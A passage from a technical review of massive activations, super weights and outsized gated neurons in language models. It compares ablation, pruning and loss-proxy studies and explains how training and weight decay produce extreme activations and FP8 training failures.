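| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 to 9.51 | massive activations zeroed: 7.26 to 18,441 (Owen and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 to 8.92 | five neurons silenced in Llama-3-8B: 5.75 to 105 (Oh, Shin and Oh) |
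| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 to 12.21 | none |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.08 to 24.04 | massive activations zeroed in Gemma-2-9B: 6.38 to 7.09 (Owen and colleagues) |

Of the five models, only the Gemma model has tolerated removal well. The general claim is still correct, because Owen and colleagues found several other models whose perplexity barely rises when their massive activations are set to zero. Perplexity rose only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B, and from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B, which has no gated neurons. By contrast, it rose from 6.40 to about $10^{24}$ in the first Gemma-7B. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations to remove.

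A model's size and family don't reliably predict how much removing its massive activations will harm it. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B are little affected, but Gemma-3-4B's perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172. Owen and colleagues noticed only a weak pattern, in which models whose massive activations jump up early and then stay level tend to be harmed more than models in which they grow in steps. The method may partly explain this, because they zeroed the values at only one layer, and where several layers contribute, the later ones can build the values up again.

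The Gemma-2 models are further protected because they normalise the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. Silencing the strongest neurons therefore changes the output's direction but has much less effect on its length. Oh, Shin and Oh silenced the entire layer without a visible loss of accuracy. Gemma-2-2B still depends on the massive activations themselves, since zeroing them raised its perplexity from 8.05 to 102, but it apparently doesn't depend on any one layer's neurons to produce them.

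Removing the top neurons breaks the 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 but not the 14-billion-parameter version. Oh, Shin and Oh suspect that dropout protects the larger model, because it sets random parts of each layer's output to zero during training and so discourages reliance on any one part. The smaller model also used dropout, so they also point to the larger model's longer training, on 4.8 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion.

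### Training the large weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a model can be adapted by training only the few weights that matter most. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these "super weights" in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 60.65 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is chance. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell from 73.3 per cent to about 26 per cent. Training each weight's neighbours in the matrix as well, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help.

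Training 4,096 random entries of the down matrices instead raised OLMo-1B's accuracy to 64.18 per cent in a single run. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a full weight matrix. It reached 66.88 per cent when applied to the attention matrices and 68.77 per cent when applied to the down matrices.

Subramanian and colleagues took the largest weights in the model as their "super weights", which differ from the ones Yu and colleagues described. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so at most a handful of the 8,192 can be super weights in the original sense, and even those may not be included. In their limitations section, Subramanian and colleagues say the training experiments used the original coordinates, but there are too few of those to make up sets of 100 or more.

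The result is still informative about large weights in general. AdamW moves each weight by a similar absolute amount whatever the size of its gradient. The same small step changes the output far more at an entry fed by a very active neuron than at a random one, and random entries could be changed this way without much harm. This is evidence that the model is sensitive to changes in large weights, which fits the ablations, but it doesn't show what those weights do.

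Subramanian and colleagues also blocked LoRA's updates at positions in the attention matrices whose row and column numbers matched those of super weights, and accuracy stayed the same. This result is even less informative, because sharing row and column numbers does not relate a weight in an attention matrix to one in a down matrix.

### What zeroing can show

An ablation to zero changes two things at once. Write a massive activation as

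$$a = \bar a + \delta$$

where $\bar a$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is the part that varies. Setting $a$ to zero removes both. Setting it to $\bar a$ removes only $\delta$, the one part that could carry information about the text. For an ordinary activation with an average near zero, the two interventions are almost the same. For the largest massive activation in Llama-2-7B, $\delta$ is typically 5.5 per cent of $\bar a$, so zeroing tests for the constant and replacement by the mean tests for the information.

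Sun, Chen and colleagues found that replacing massive activations with their mean values did no harm in Llama-2-7B. Owen and colleagues did the same in every model where they found massive activations, and perplexity almost never changed by more than a few hundredths.

Much of that extension was bound to succeed because their main runs began every text with the special start token. The value at the first position was therefore always the same, and replacing it with its mean changed nothing. The replacement is a real test only at later spike tokens, or without a start token. Sun, Chen and colleagues left the start token out by default, so the first word varied and their result is stronger evidence.

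Zeroing the outsized neuron damages the model because the model depends on a constant that the neuron helps supply. Without the neuron, the first token stops being an attention sink, and every later token loses a fixed contribution to its attention output. The neuron does not compute anything about the text that later layers use, so it would be a mistake to describe it as the place where a model stores its ability to write or reason, even though both abilities vanish when it is removed.

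The size of the collapse also does not measure how important the constant is. Perplexity rose to infinity when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, but only to 8,977 when Owen and colleagues did so with a start token. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing three entries gave an infinite perplexity, while silencing five whole neurons, a more complete removal, gave 105 on the same text collection. The set-ups differ, but this pattern would be expected if part of the damage came from giving the later layers a first-token vector of a kind they never received in training. Removal also shrinks the RMSNorm divisor, which adds to the disturbance. Removing the massive activations while holding the divisor at its usual value would separate the two effects.

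Fine-tuning can also partly remove this dependence. Oh, Shin and Oh fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps while randomly zeroing entries in the top five neurons' gate and up rows, lowering the rate from 80 per cent to zero. When they then silenced the top three neurons, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 72.7 with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. After the same fine-tuning without the random zeroing, it fell from 76.1 to 40.3. The protection was much weaker with plain LoRA, where silencing left accuracy at 47.7 with the random zeroing and 40.4 without it.

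A few hundred fine-tuning steps are too few for a model to relearn language from scratch, so the abilities that disappear in an ablation must survive mostly in the other weights. The accuracy scores don't show whether the fine-tuned model no longer depended on a massive activation or had learned to produce one with other neurons.

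## Whether a large norm means a large influence

Neuron 7890 has exceptionally large weights, and zeroing weights like these disables several models. Both facts concern only a few neurons in early layers, so we can't infer from them whether larger weights go with a larger effect on the model's predictions for most of the about 350,000 gated neurons in Llama-2-7B.

### Capacity, match and sensitivity

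Li and colleagues named these neurons "super neurons" for their "capacity to capture and amplify signals". A neuron's norm measures this capacity. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the input must also align with the trigger direction before a massive activation appears. For the neuron to have a large influence, the loss must also depend on what it writes.

Let $a_j$ be the neuron's activation at a token, and let $\gamma$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feed-forward network's output there. With the gate wide open and the learned scales folded into the rows,

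$$|a_j\,(d_j\cdot\gamma)| \approx \underbrace{n\,\|g_j\|\,\|u_j\|\,\|d_j\|}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{|\cos(g_j,h)\cos(u_j,h)|}_{\text{match}}\;\underbrace{\|\gamma\|\,|\cos(d_j,\gamma)|}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the loss changes when the neuron's output grows or shrinks by a small fraction. Training fixes only the first factor on the right. The other two change with every token and can easily outweigh it, as the match with the input did in the earlier worked example. A neuron's influence also depends on how often it responds. If two neurons respond equally strongly, but one does so at every tenth token and the other at every thousandth, their mean squared effects differ by a factor of 100.

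### The loss proxy

A study from April 2026 estimated all three factors together for every feed-forward neuron in several models. It starts from an ablation. Removing neuron $j$ changes the network's output by $-a_j d_j$, and a second-order expansion of the loss gives

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx -a_j\,(d_j\cdot\gamma)+\tfrac12\,a_j^2\,d_j^\top H\,d_j$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The study drops the first term. This is reasonable for a trained model, because the average of $a_j(d_j\cdot\gamma)$ over the training text is the slope of the loss as the whole down column is rescaled, and training pushes that slope towards zero.

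Computing $H$ for a large model is impractical. The study replaces it with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a change, and estimates that matrix from gradients as $\gamma\gamma^\top$. Writing $s_j = d_j\cdot\gamma$ for the projected gradient, the result is the loss proxy:

$$\text{LP}_j=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_j^2\,(d_j\cdot\gamma)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a_j s_j)^2\big]$$

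Unlike the up norm, the proxy doesn't change when the up row is multiplied by $c$ and the down column is divided by $c$, because $a_j$ grows by a factor of $c$ and $s_j$ shrinks by the same factor. But it scores each neuron separately, so it misses cases where two neurons are redundant with each other. It is also a local estimate, which matters a lot for neurons with very large weights.

### How concentrated the loss proxy is

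In the main experiment, the researchers ran 64 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2 through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. They called the top 1 per cent of each layer, or 143 neurons, supernodes. In the median layer, supernodes accounted for 58.7 per cent of the summed loss proxy. The highest-scoring neuron's score was typically 2,657 times the layer's mean, or about 19 per cent of the layer's total.

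| Model | Share held by the top 1 per cent, median layer | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 33.0%, 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 45.1%, 98.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 31.3%, 97.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.1% | 42.0%, 99.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.7% | 33.3%, 94.1% |

Elsewhere the study gives 40.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. That figure comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-70B that aggregated both models with one matched protocol, while 58.7 per cent is the median of 32 separate layer shares. The two figures can differ widely without either being wrong. If three layers had shares of 30, 59 and 70 per cent, the median would be 59, but a pooled share would be close to 30 if the first layer had by far the largest total.

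The matched comparison also separates the ingredients of the proxy:

| Score | Top 1 per cent, 8B model | Top 1 per cent, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared activation | 27.0% | 21.1% |
| Mean squared projected gradient | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Product of those two means | 38.3% | 32.1% |
| Loss proxy | 40.2% | 61.4% |

The last two rows differ because the mean of a product is not the product of the means:

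$$\mathbb{E}[a_j^2 s_j^2]=\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_j^2]+\text{Cov}(a_j^2,s_j^2)$$

The covariance adds little to the concentration in the 8B model but accounts for nearly half of it in the 70B model, so the top neurons in the 70B model tend to be active at the tokens where their output matters. The weights alone do not directly measure this tendency.

### Removing half of the neurons

The researchers then deleted half of all feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining, and varied the rule for choosing them.

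| Neurons removed first | Supernodes removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6.2 |
| lowest loss proxy, supernodes protected | none | 55.8 |
| smallest activations | 19.6% | 65.5 |
| smallest weights, scaled by their typical inputs | 24.3% | 989 |
| smallest weights | 41.7% | 9,790 |
| random | about 50% expected | 17,429 |
| supernodes | all | 811,894 |

The last perplexity is worse than that of uniform guessing, which would be 128,256.

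The row for the smallest weights is the most relevant to norms. Keeping the neurons with the largest weights still lost 41.7 per cent of the supernodes, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. This rule is similar to the norm tests within one layer but not the same, because it sums the absolute values of a neuron's weights and ranks neurons across the whole model.

The damage from pruning seems to depend as much on which supernodes are removed as on how many. Pruning the neurons with the smallest activations removed a fifth of the supernodes but raised perplexity only to 65.5, whereas another pruning rule removed 15.5 per cent of them and raised it to 109.7. Ordinary neurons also matter, since removing half of the model's neurons while keeping every supernode still raised perplexity ninefold.

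Explicitly protecting the supernodes added almost nothing at this level of pruning, because ranking by loss proxy already kept nearly all of them. When the researchers protected random neurons instead and ranked the rest by loss proxy, perplexity was 55.9. In OLMo-2-7B, ranking by loss proxy did no better than ranking by scaled weights (perplexity 15.43 against 15.20), although the loss proxy is more concentrated in this model than in the other four.

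### Weight norms against the loss proxy

An appendix to the study compares each neuron's loss proxy with simpler properties. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The values are medians over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Property | Rank correlation with the loss proxy |
|---|---|
| Mean squared activation | 0.321 |
| Gate norm | 0.154 |
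| Down norm | −0.003 |
| Up norm | −0.005 |

For ordinary neurons, the norm of the up row or down column does not predict the neuron's effect on the loss. Scale can move between the two without changing the neuron's output, so the product of their norms could be a better predictor than either alone. It should be only slightly better if weight decay has roughly balanced the two norms, as expected, because each then ranks neurons much as the product would. The gate norm, which is unaffected by this exchange of scale, has a weak positive correlation with the effect on the loss.

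These correlations can't show whether outsized neurons are supernodes, because there are too few of them to change the result noticeably. If five neurons out of 14,336 came top in both rankings, they would add only about 0.001 to the correlation. A better test would be to count how many of the few neurons with the largest norms in each layer are supernodes.

### Different texts, different neurons

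The study measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The last column converts each index into a count.

| Two sets of 143 neurons | Jaccard index | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Top by loss proxy, top by activation | 5.4% | 15 |
| Top by loss proxy on two kinds of text | 6.1% | 16 |
| Top by activation on two kinds of text | about 23% | about 53 |
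| Two random sets | 0.5% | 1 or 2 |

The texts were WikiText, general web text, program code and scientific papers. Most of the neurons with the highest loss proxy on one kind of text are not among the highest on another, but the overlap is more than ten times what would be expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The proxy averages a squared product with rare, very large values, and 64 passages may be too few to rank neurons reliably. For one version of the pruning method, perplexity on WikiText after removing half the neurons fell from 79.3 with 32 WikiText passages to 55.7 with 64 and 48.4 with 128. With 128 passages of web text it was 40.3. Since web text gave better scores even for a WikiText test, the low overlap exaggerates how much the important neurons differ. Comparing two separate samples of WikiText would show how much of the difference is noise.

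### Why fixed neurons and changing neurons are compatible

The outsized neurons of the spike layer respond to nearly every possible first token, so the same few are active in almost every text. This is consistent with the shifting supernodes, because the overlap figures average over 143 neurons in each of many layers, and two or three fixed neurons in one early layer would hardly change them.

The loss proxy may also underestimate the influence of outsized neurons because, as Peng and colleagues note, later layers receive only the direction of the stream vector. Suppose a single neuron lengthens the first token's vector from about 3.5 to 932, the growth Wang and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B, by adding a vector at right angles to the original. Doubling the neuron's output would then turn the resulting vector by about 0.1 degrees, while removing it would turn the vector by about 90 degrees.

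The loss proxy uses gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to a neuron rather than the effect of removing it. A neuron can therefore have a small proxy and still be indispensable. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that enlarging the super weight had little effect, although zeroing it destroyed the model. The gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero, because later layers have to cancel the massive activation and its size may matter there. Computing the proxy for neurons 198 and 2427 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B would be a direct test.

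Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, yet its loss proxy is the most concentrated of the five models in the table. Supernodes therefore don't depend on massive activations.

A further experiment in the supernode study replaced supernode activations with their means, which did serious damage. In the earlier results, replacing massive activations with their means was harmless in Llama-2-7B. The difference suggests that supernodes carry information about the text, but the two means can be very different. An outsized neuron with an activation of 5,000 at the first of 512 tokens and almost zero elsewhere has a mean of about 10 over all positions, so giving it that value everywhere would remove the massive activation. If the supernodes include such neurons, part of the damage would come from the loss of a constant.

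### Neurons that separate syntax below zero

Kong and colleagues selected neurons by the shape of their pre-activation distribution. They recorded each neuron's pre-activations on WikiText-2, rescaled them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and compared the result with a bell curve using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. The rescaling makes this score independent of the gate row's norm, so multiplying the row by 10 would not change it.

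High-scoring neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs, often with both values below zero. SiLU can remove most of the difference between two negative values. For example, it would turn −1 and −6 into −0.27 and −0.015, reducing the difference from 5 to about 0.25. In Pythia-1.4B, an ungated model, neuron 5176 separates words such as "for" and "the" in this way, and both values were negative in eight of its ten most separated pairs. Pairs with two negative values are rarer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the values more often have opposite signs.

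Kong and colleagues then set only the negative pre-activations of the top-scoring 1 per cent of neurons to zero. For comparison, they did the same to the lowest-scoring neurons, adding more until perplexity rose by the same amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, that required 40 per cent of all neurons. TSE is a grammar test in which the model has to pick the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50.

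| Model | TSE, intact | Top 1 per cent clamped | Control with matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

On eight tests of other abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, the control lowered scores by 11 points on average, compared with 4 for clamping the selected neurons. Because the control was matched, these results are strong evidence that the selected neurons matter especially for grammar in Llama and Mistral. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where clamping the top 1 per cent lowered the grammar score much less and did more harm than the control on four of the eight other tests. On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, Llama's score fell only from 81.2 to 77.5, so the model kept most of its grammatical ability.

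### Weights multiplied by their gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score single weights instead of neurons. The score of a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\text{WAG}_i=-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

which gives the first-order change in loss when the weight shrinks by a small fraction, divided by that fraction. It is closely related to the loss proxy. Adding up the scores along a neuron's down column gives minus the sum of $a_j s_j$ over all tokens, the same product that the proxy squares. Without the square, positive and negative contributions can cancel. Datta and colleagues do find that the average score in every layer is close to zero.

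In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, roughly one in two million, brought accuracy on most of the tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not consistently have this effect. With 8,000 extreme-scoring weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B answered an arithmetic problem about a boy named Greg by printing his name over and over. It still solved the problem when the zeroed weights were chosen by size or gradient.

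The result shows that large weights and sensitive weights are different sets, but the theory behind the score doesn't explain the collapse. To first order, setting a weight to zero should change the loss by its score, so zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should improve the model. But this also destroys the model. The linear estimate fails because removing the weights completely is too large a change.

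Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, far from the early super weights. One possible explanation is that RMSNorm makes the loss insensitive to small changes in the massive activations, though Datta and colleagues did not test this.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for particular answers. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with a plural verb. They scored each neuron at each position by multiplying its activation, or the change in its activation between paired sentences, by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

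Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different positions as separate units, so replacing an outsized neuron outside the circuit with its average preserves its usual large value at the first token. The 200 neurons are therefore enough only when the rest of the model supplies its usual constant values. The scoring method also holds attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which leaves out any effect a neuron has by creating an attention sink.

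The selected neurons change with the question. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned model. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting neuron 8079 in layer 23 alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

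Twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Arora and colleagues removed them by hand because they seemed to carry no task-specific information. Each is in a different layer, from 2 to 23, so they don't include neurons 198 and 2427 of layer 1. A fixed set of neurons can therefore be active throughout a text without being the outsized neurons of the spike layer. These twelve could account for some of the overlap between supernodes on different texts, but no published comparison tests this.

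### A neuron known only by its norm

A large product of the three norms means that the neuron could write a long vector if it received a matching input. If the neuron is also in an early layer and its gate and up rows are nearly parallel, it is worth checking its activation on the first token and, if that activation is very large, ablating the neuron.

In other layers, a large norm is much weaker evidence of influence. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between norm and effect on the loss is near zero, so an up row twice the usual length gives no reason to expect a neuron to have an above-average effect. An ordinary norm is equally poor evidence that a neuron is safe to remove. Estimating a neuron's influence requires running the model on text, preferably of several kinds, because a neuron that hardly matters for encyclopaedia articles may matter for program code.

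## Why training produces them and whether a model needs them

Random initial weights give the gate rows in a layer almost the same length, so the long, nearly parallel rows of a neuron like 7890 must come from training. They develop partly because a gated neuron multiplies its two rows' dot products with the input, which makes each row's growth depend on the size of the other row's dot product.

### How the two rows grow together

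Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For a gated neuron with activation $a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$, the effects of the two rows on the activation are

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u}=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\;h,\qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial g}=\text{SiLU}'(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\;h$$

When $g\cdot h$ is large and positive, SiLU's output is close to its input and its slope is close to 1, so the gradients of the neuron's activation with respect to $u$ and $g$ are close to $(g\cdot h)\,h$ and $(u\cdot h)\,h$. Both rows then move along $h$, and the size of each row's step depends on the other row's dot product with $h$.

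Suppose that the same input keeps coming back and that the loss falls at a constant rate $\rho$ as the activation rises. Let $p=g\cdot h$ and $q=u\cdot h$ be the two readings, and let $n$ be the squared length of the input. With very small steps,

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}(p+q)=\rho n\,(p+q),\qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}(p-q)=-\rho n\,(p-q)$$

The sum of the two readings grows exponentially while their difference shrinks. For example, readings of 3 and 1 become 4.5 and 3.5 when their sum has doubled, and 8.25 and 7.75 when it has doubled again. The activation, which is their product, grows from 3 to about 16 and then to about 64. If the loss falls as the activation becomes more negative, the same equations drive the two rows in opposite directions.

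The down column is also part of the feedback loop, because its gradient is proportional to the activation and $\rho$ is proportional to the column's length. An ungated neuron therefore has a similar loop between its one reading row and its output column, and a gated neuron adds a third vector. Unlike in the equations, $\rho$ falls in real training once a larger activation no longer helps, and the AdamW optimiser prevents truly exponential growth by rescaling each weight's gradient. The gated neuron's two reading rows still move in nearly the same direction, because the signs of the entries of $h$ set the signs of both updates.

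### What weight decay adds

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, worked out where this process ends if training also penalises the squared lengths of the two rows. At a point where the weights have stopped changing, the gradient of the loss balances the penalty. If every token's gate is either far open or firmly closed, the balance is

$$u=A\,g,\qquad g=A\,u,\qquad A=-\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{t}\delta_t\,h_t h_t^{\top}$$

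Here $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, the sum runs over the tokens that open the gate, and $\delta_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation at token $t$. Substituting one equation into the other gives $u=A^2u$. Fishman and colleagues conclude from this that $u=g$ or $u=-g$.

That last step needs one more condition. The matrix $A$ can have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, with perpendicular eigenvectors $a$ and $b$. Then $u=a+b$ and $g=a-b$ also solve the equations, and these two rows have the same length but can be at any angle to each other. With open gates, such a neuron computes $(a\cdot h)^2-(b\cdot h)^2$, which is positive for some inputs and negative for others.

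This gap in the proof helps explain why most neurons in trained models have nearly perpendicular rows. Training can leave a neuron's rows that way if its strong activations are useful with both signs. The rows have to align only if $A$ lacks one of the two eigenvalues, for example because a change in the same direction lowers the loss at every token that opens the gate. An outsized neuron that responds to a single trigger direction fits that case well.

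The assumption about the gates is also demanding, because the proof needs the slope of the sigmoid function to be close to zero. As evidence for the assumption, the final version of the paper reports that the pre-activation of one outlier neuron is above 1 in absolute value for about 99 per cent of tokens. But at 1 the slope is still 0.197, compared with a maximum of 0.25, and it falls below 0.01 only at about 4.6.

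Without weight decay, the parts of the two rows at right angles to the recurring input would keep their random starting values. Weight decay gradually removes those parts and leaves the part that both rows share. Fishman and colleagues note that even weak decay has this effect, and that weaker decay allows longer rows.

### The late failure of an 8-bit training run

The paper came out of a problem with training in FP8, an 8-bit number format. FP8 training is faster than training in the usual 16-bit format, BF16, but FP8 covers a much narrower range of values. To make the values fit, the software multiplies them by a scale based on the largest values from recent steps, so a sudden spike can exceed the range before the scale adjusts.

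Fishman and colleagues trained a model with the Llama-2-7B design in both BF16 and FP8. The FP8 run's loss stayed close to the BF16 run's for about 200 billion tokens, then rose sharply. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, so they had not reached this point.

They traced the spikes to the product inside the gated neurons and plotted how one of the neurons responsible changed during training. Its gate and up rows were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion tokens. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, the correlation rose steeply and the norms of both rows grew. Other neurons developed strong negative correlations, as the theory allows.

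When the researchers kept only the input to the down matrix in BF16, the failure disappeared, which is good evidence that the gated product caused it. Their remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, multiplies each neuron's up reading by a scale before rounding and divides by the same scale after the down matrix. This works because moving a factor $c$ between the up row and the down column leaves the neuron's output unchanged, apart from rounding. A model trained this way reached a perplexity of 5.55 on WikiText, compared with 5.59 in BF16, and training was up to 34 per cent faster.

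The plotted neuron shows that a gated neuron's rows can lengthen and align during ordinary training. But it is probably not a counterpart of neuron 7890, because Fishman and colleagues describe the plotted neuron's spikes as sporadic, whereas massive activations appear at the start of nearly every text. The timing doesn't fit either, since similar 7B models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained for only 100 billion tokens already had massive activations of nearly 4,000.

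### Later work on low-precision training

A year later, Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, questioned whether alignment was the whole explanation. They trained a model whose feed-forward neurons have no gate and instead square their positive readings. Such a neuron acts like a gated neuron whose two rows are identical from the first training step. If quadratic growth were enough to produce extreme outliers, this model should have had them early.

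The model trained smoothly for 420 billion tokens, and its measure of outliers stayed orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama design. The model's design also normalised each block's output instead of its input, and normalised the queries and keys in attention. So quadratic growth doesn't lead to extreme outliers in every architecture, but the experiment changed too many parts at once to show which change prevented them.

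Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran a harder test with attention in FP8. Every standard design they tried failed before 20 billion tokens, including Llama 3 with Smooth-SwiGLU. Protecting the gated product is therefore not enough when other calculations also use a number format with a narrow range.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* tracks outliers during training with 4-bit numbers. Early on, large values appear briefly in one coordinate after another. By step 15,000 they have settled in a small, fixed set of coordinates, which the paper calls hot channels. The researchers used this stability to correct the rounding errors in those channels. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the correction and extra precision for the most sensitive operations together reduced the loss gap relative to BF16 training from 0.94 to 0.58 per cent.

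The same paper compares a Qwen model with one that uses linear attention, and finds that gate and up weights align more closely in the Qwen model. The paper averages alignment over all the neurons in a layer, so the average could rise without any neuron developing very large weights.

*PowLU* (2026) tests a replacement for SwiGLU that amplifies large inputs less. Models using it, with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters, had fewer outliers and fewer sudden jumps in loss than SwiGLU models, and performed about as well. None of the other studies changed the activation function in a model this large, but the outliers measured here may not be massive activations at the first token.

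### When massive activations appear

The low-precision studies cover any extreme value. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations in particular. They used Pythia, a family of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and more than 150 public checkpoints each. At a selection of these checkpoints (37 for the 1-billion-parameter model), they divided the largest value in each layer's residual stream by the median and averaged the ratio over ten texts.

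No model had massive activations at initialisation. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. Two patterns appeared:

| Layers | Course of the ratio during training |
|---|---|
| The first few and the last one or two | rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps, then declines |
| The middle layers | climbs roughly with the logarithm of training time and is still rising at the end |

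In the 1-billion-parameter model, layers 0 to 2 and layer 15 show the first pattern, and layers 3 to 14 show the second. The residual stream carries a massive activation almost unchanged through the middle of a model, so the curves for those twelve layers largely show the same measurement repeated.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted all the curves with one formula,

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x}\log x+K,\qquad x=\gamma t+t_0$$

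where $t$ is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. It explained 98.4 per cent of the variation on average across 188 layers. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a flexible formula with five constants will fit most smooth curves well and neighbouring layers are far from independent. The ratio can also fall because the median rises, so the decline in the outer layers doesn't have to mean that the largest values shrink.

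Pythia has no gated neurons, so its massive activations develop without a gate row aligning with an up row. They develop gradually from early in training. The study doesn't record the weights of individual neurons, so it is unclear whether the weights of a few neurons grow as the activations do.

*Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) introduced the loss proxy and computed it at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a gated model. The top 1 per cent of neurons held an increasing share of the proxy's total during training, even though the finished model has no massive activations.

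### Changing one part of a 7B model at a time

Checkpoints show when massive activations appear. To find out which parts of the design they depend on, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one setting in each run. They measured the largest activation, the share of attention heads with a sink, and the perplexity on web text.

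| Change from the standard model | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SwiGLU, weight decay 0.1) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| GELU feed-forward network | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| single linear layer as feed-forward network | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| attention layers in place of feed-forward networks | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| no weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
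| 200 billion training tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| fixed gate on each attention head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

A model doesn't need gated neurons to produce very large values. A GELU network reaches almost the same peak, and the 12 per cent difference means little, since a small change to one AdamW setting moved the peak more, from 3,818 to 2,832. With a linear layer or attention alone, large values still appear, but they build up over several layers and reach less than a fifth of the standard peak. SwiGLU and GELU networks can produce most of the growth in a single step, so a nonlinear network can amplify efficiently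 with or without gating.

Removing weight decay more than tripled the peak, although the model became slightly worse and had fewer sinks. Because of RMSNorm, further growth of a massive activation hardly affects later layers, so weight decay probably limits that growth much more than the loss does. Weight decay also helps to align the rows. The two effects are compatible because weight decay can turn the rows towards each other while keeping them shorter than they would otherwise be.

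The extra normalisation limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. With it, the peak fell by 86 per cent, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed. A further variant also restricted the input normalisation to queries and keys. The peak then fell to 92, and 42 per cent of heads still had a sink.

### What the activations leave out about the neurons

The results for all of these runs include activations but not the weight norms of individual neurons. A higher peak can come from longer gate or up rows, a longer down column, a closer match with the input, more neurons writing to the same coordinate, or several layers adding to that coordinate. If the peak of 12,275 came entirely from one neuron's three weight vectors growing by the same factor, each would need to be only 48 per cent longer than in the standard model.

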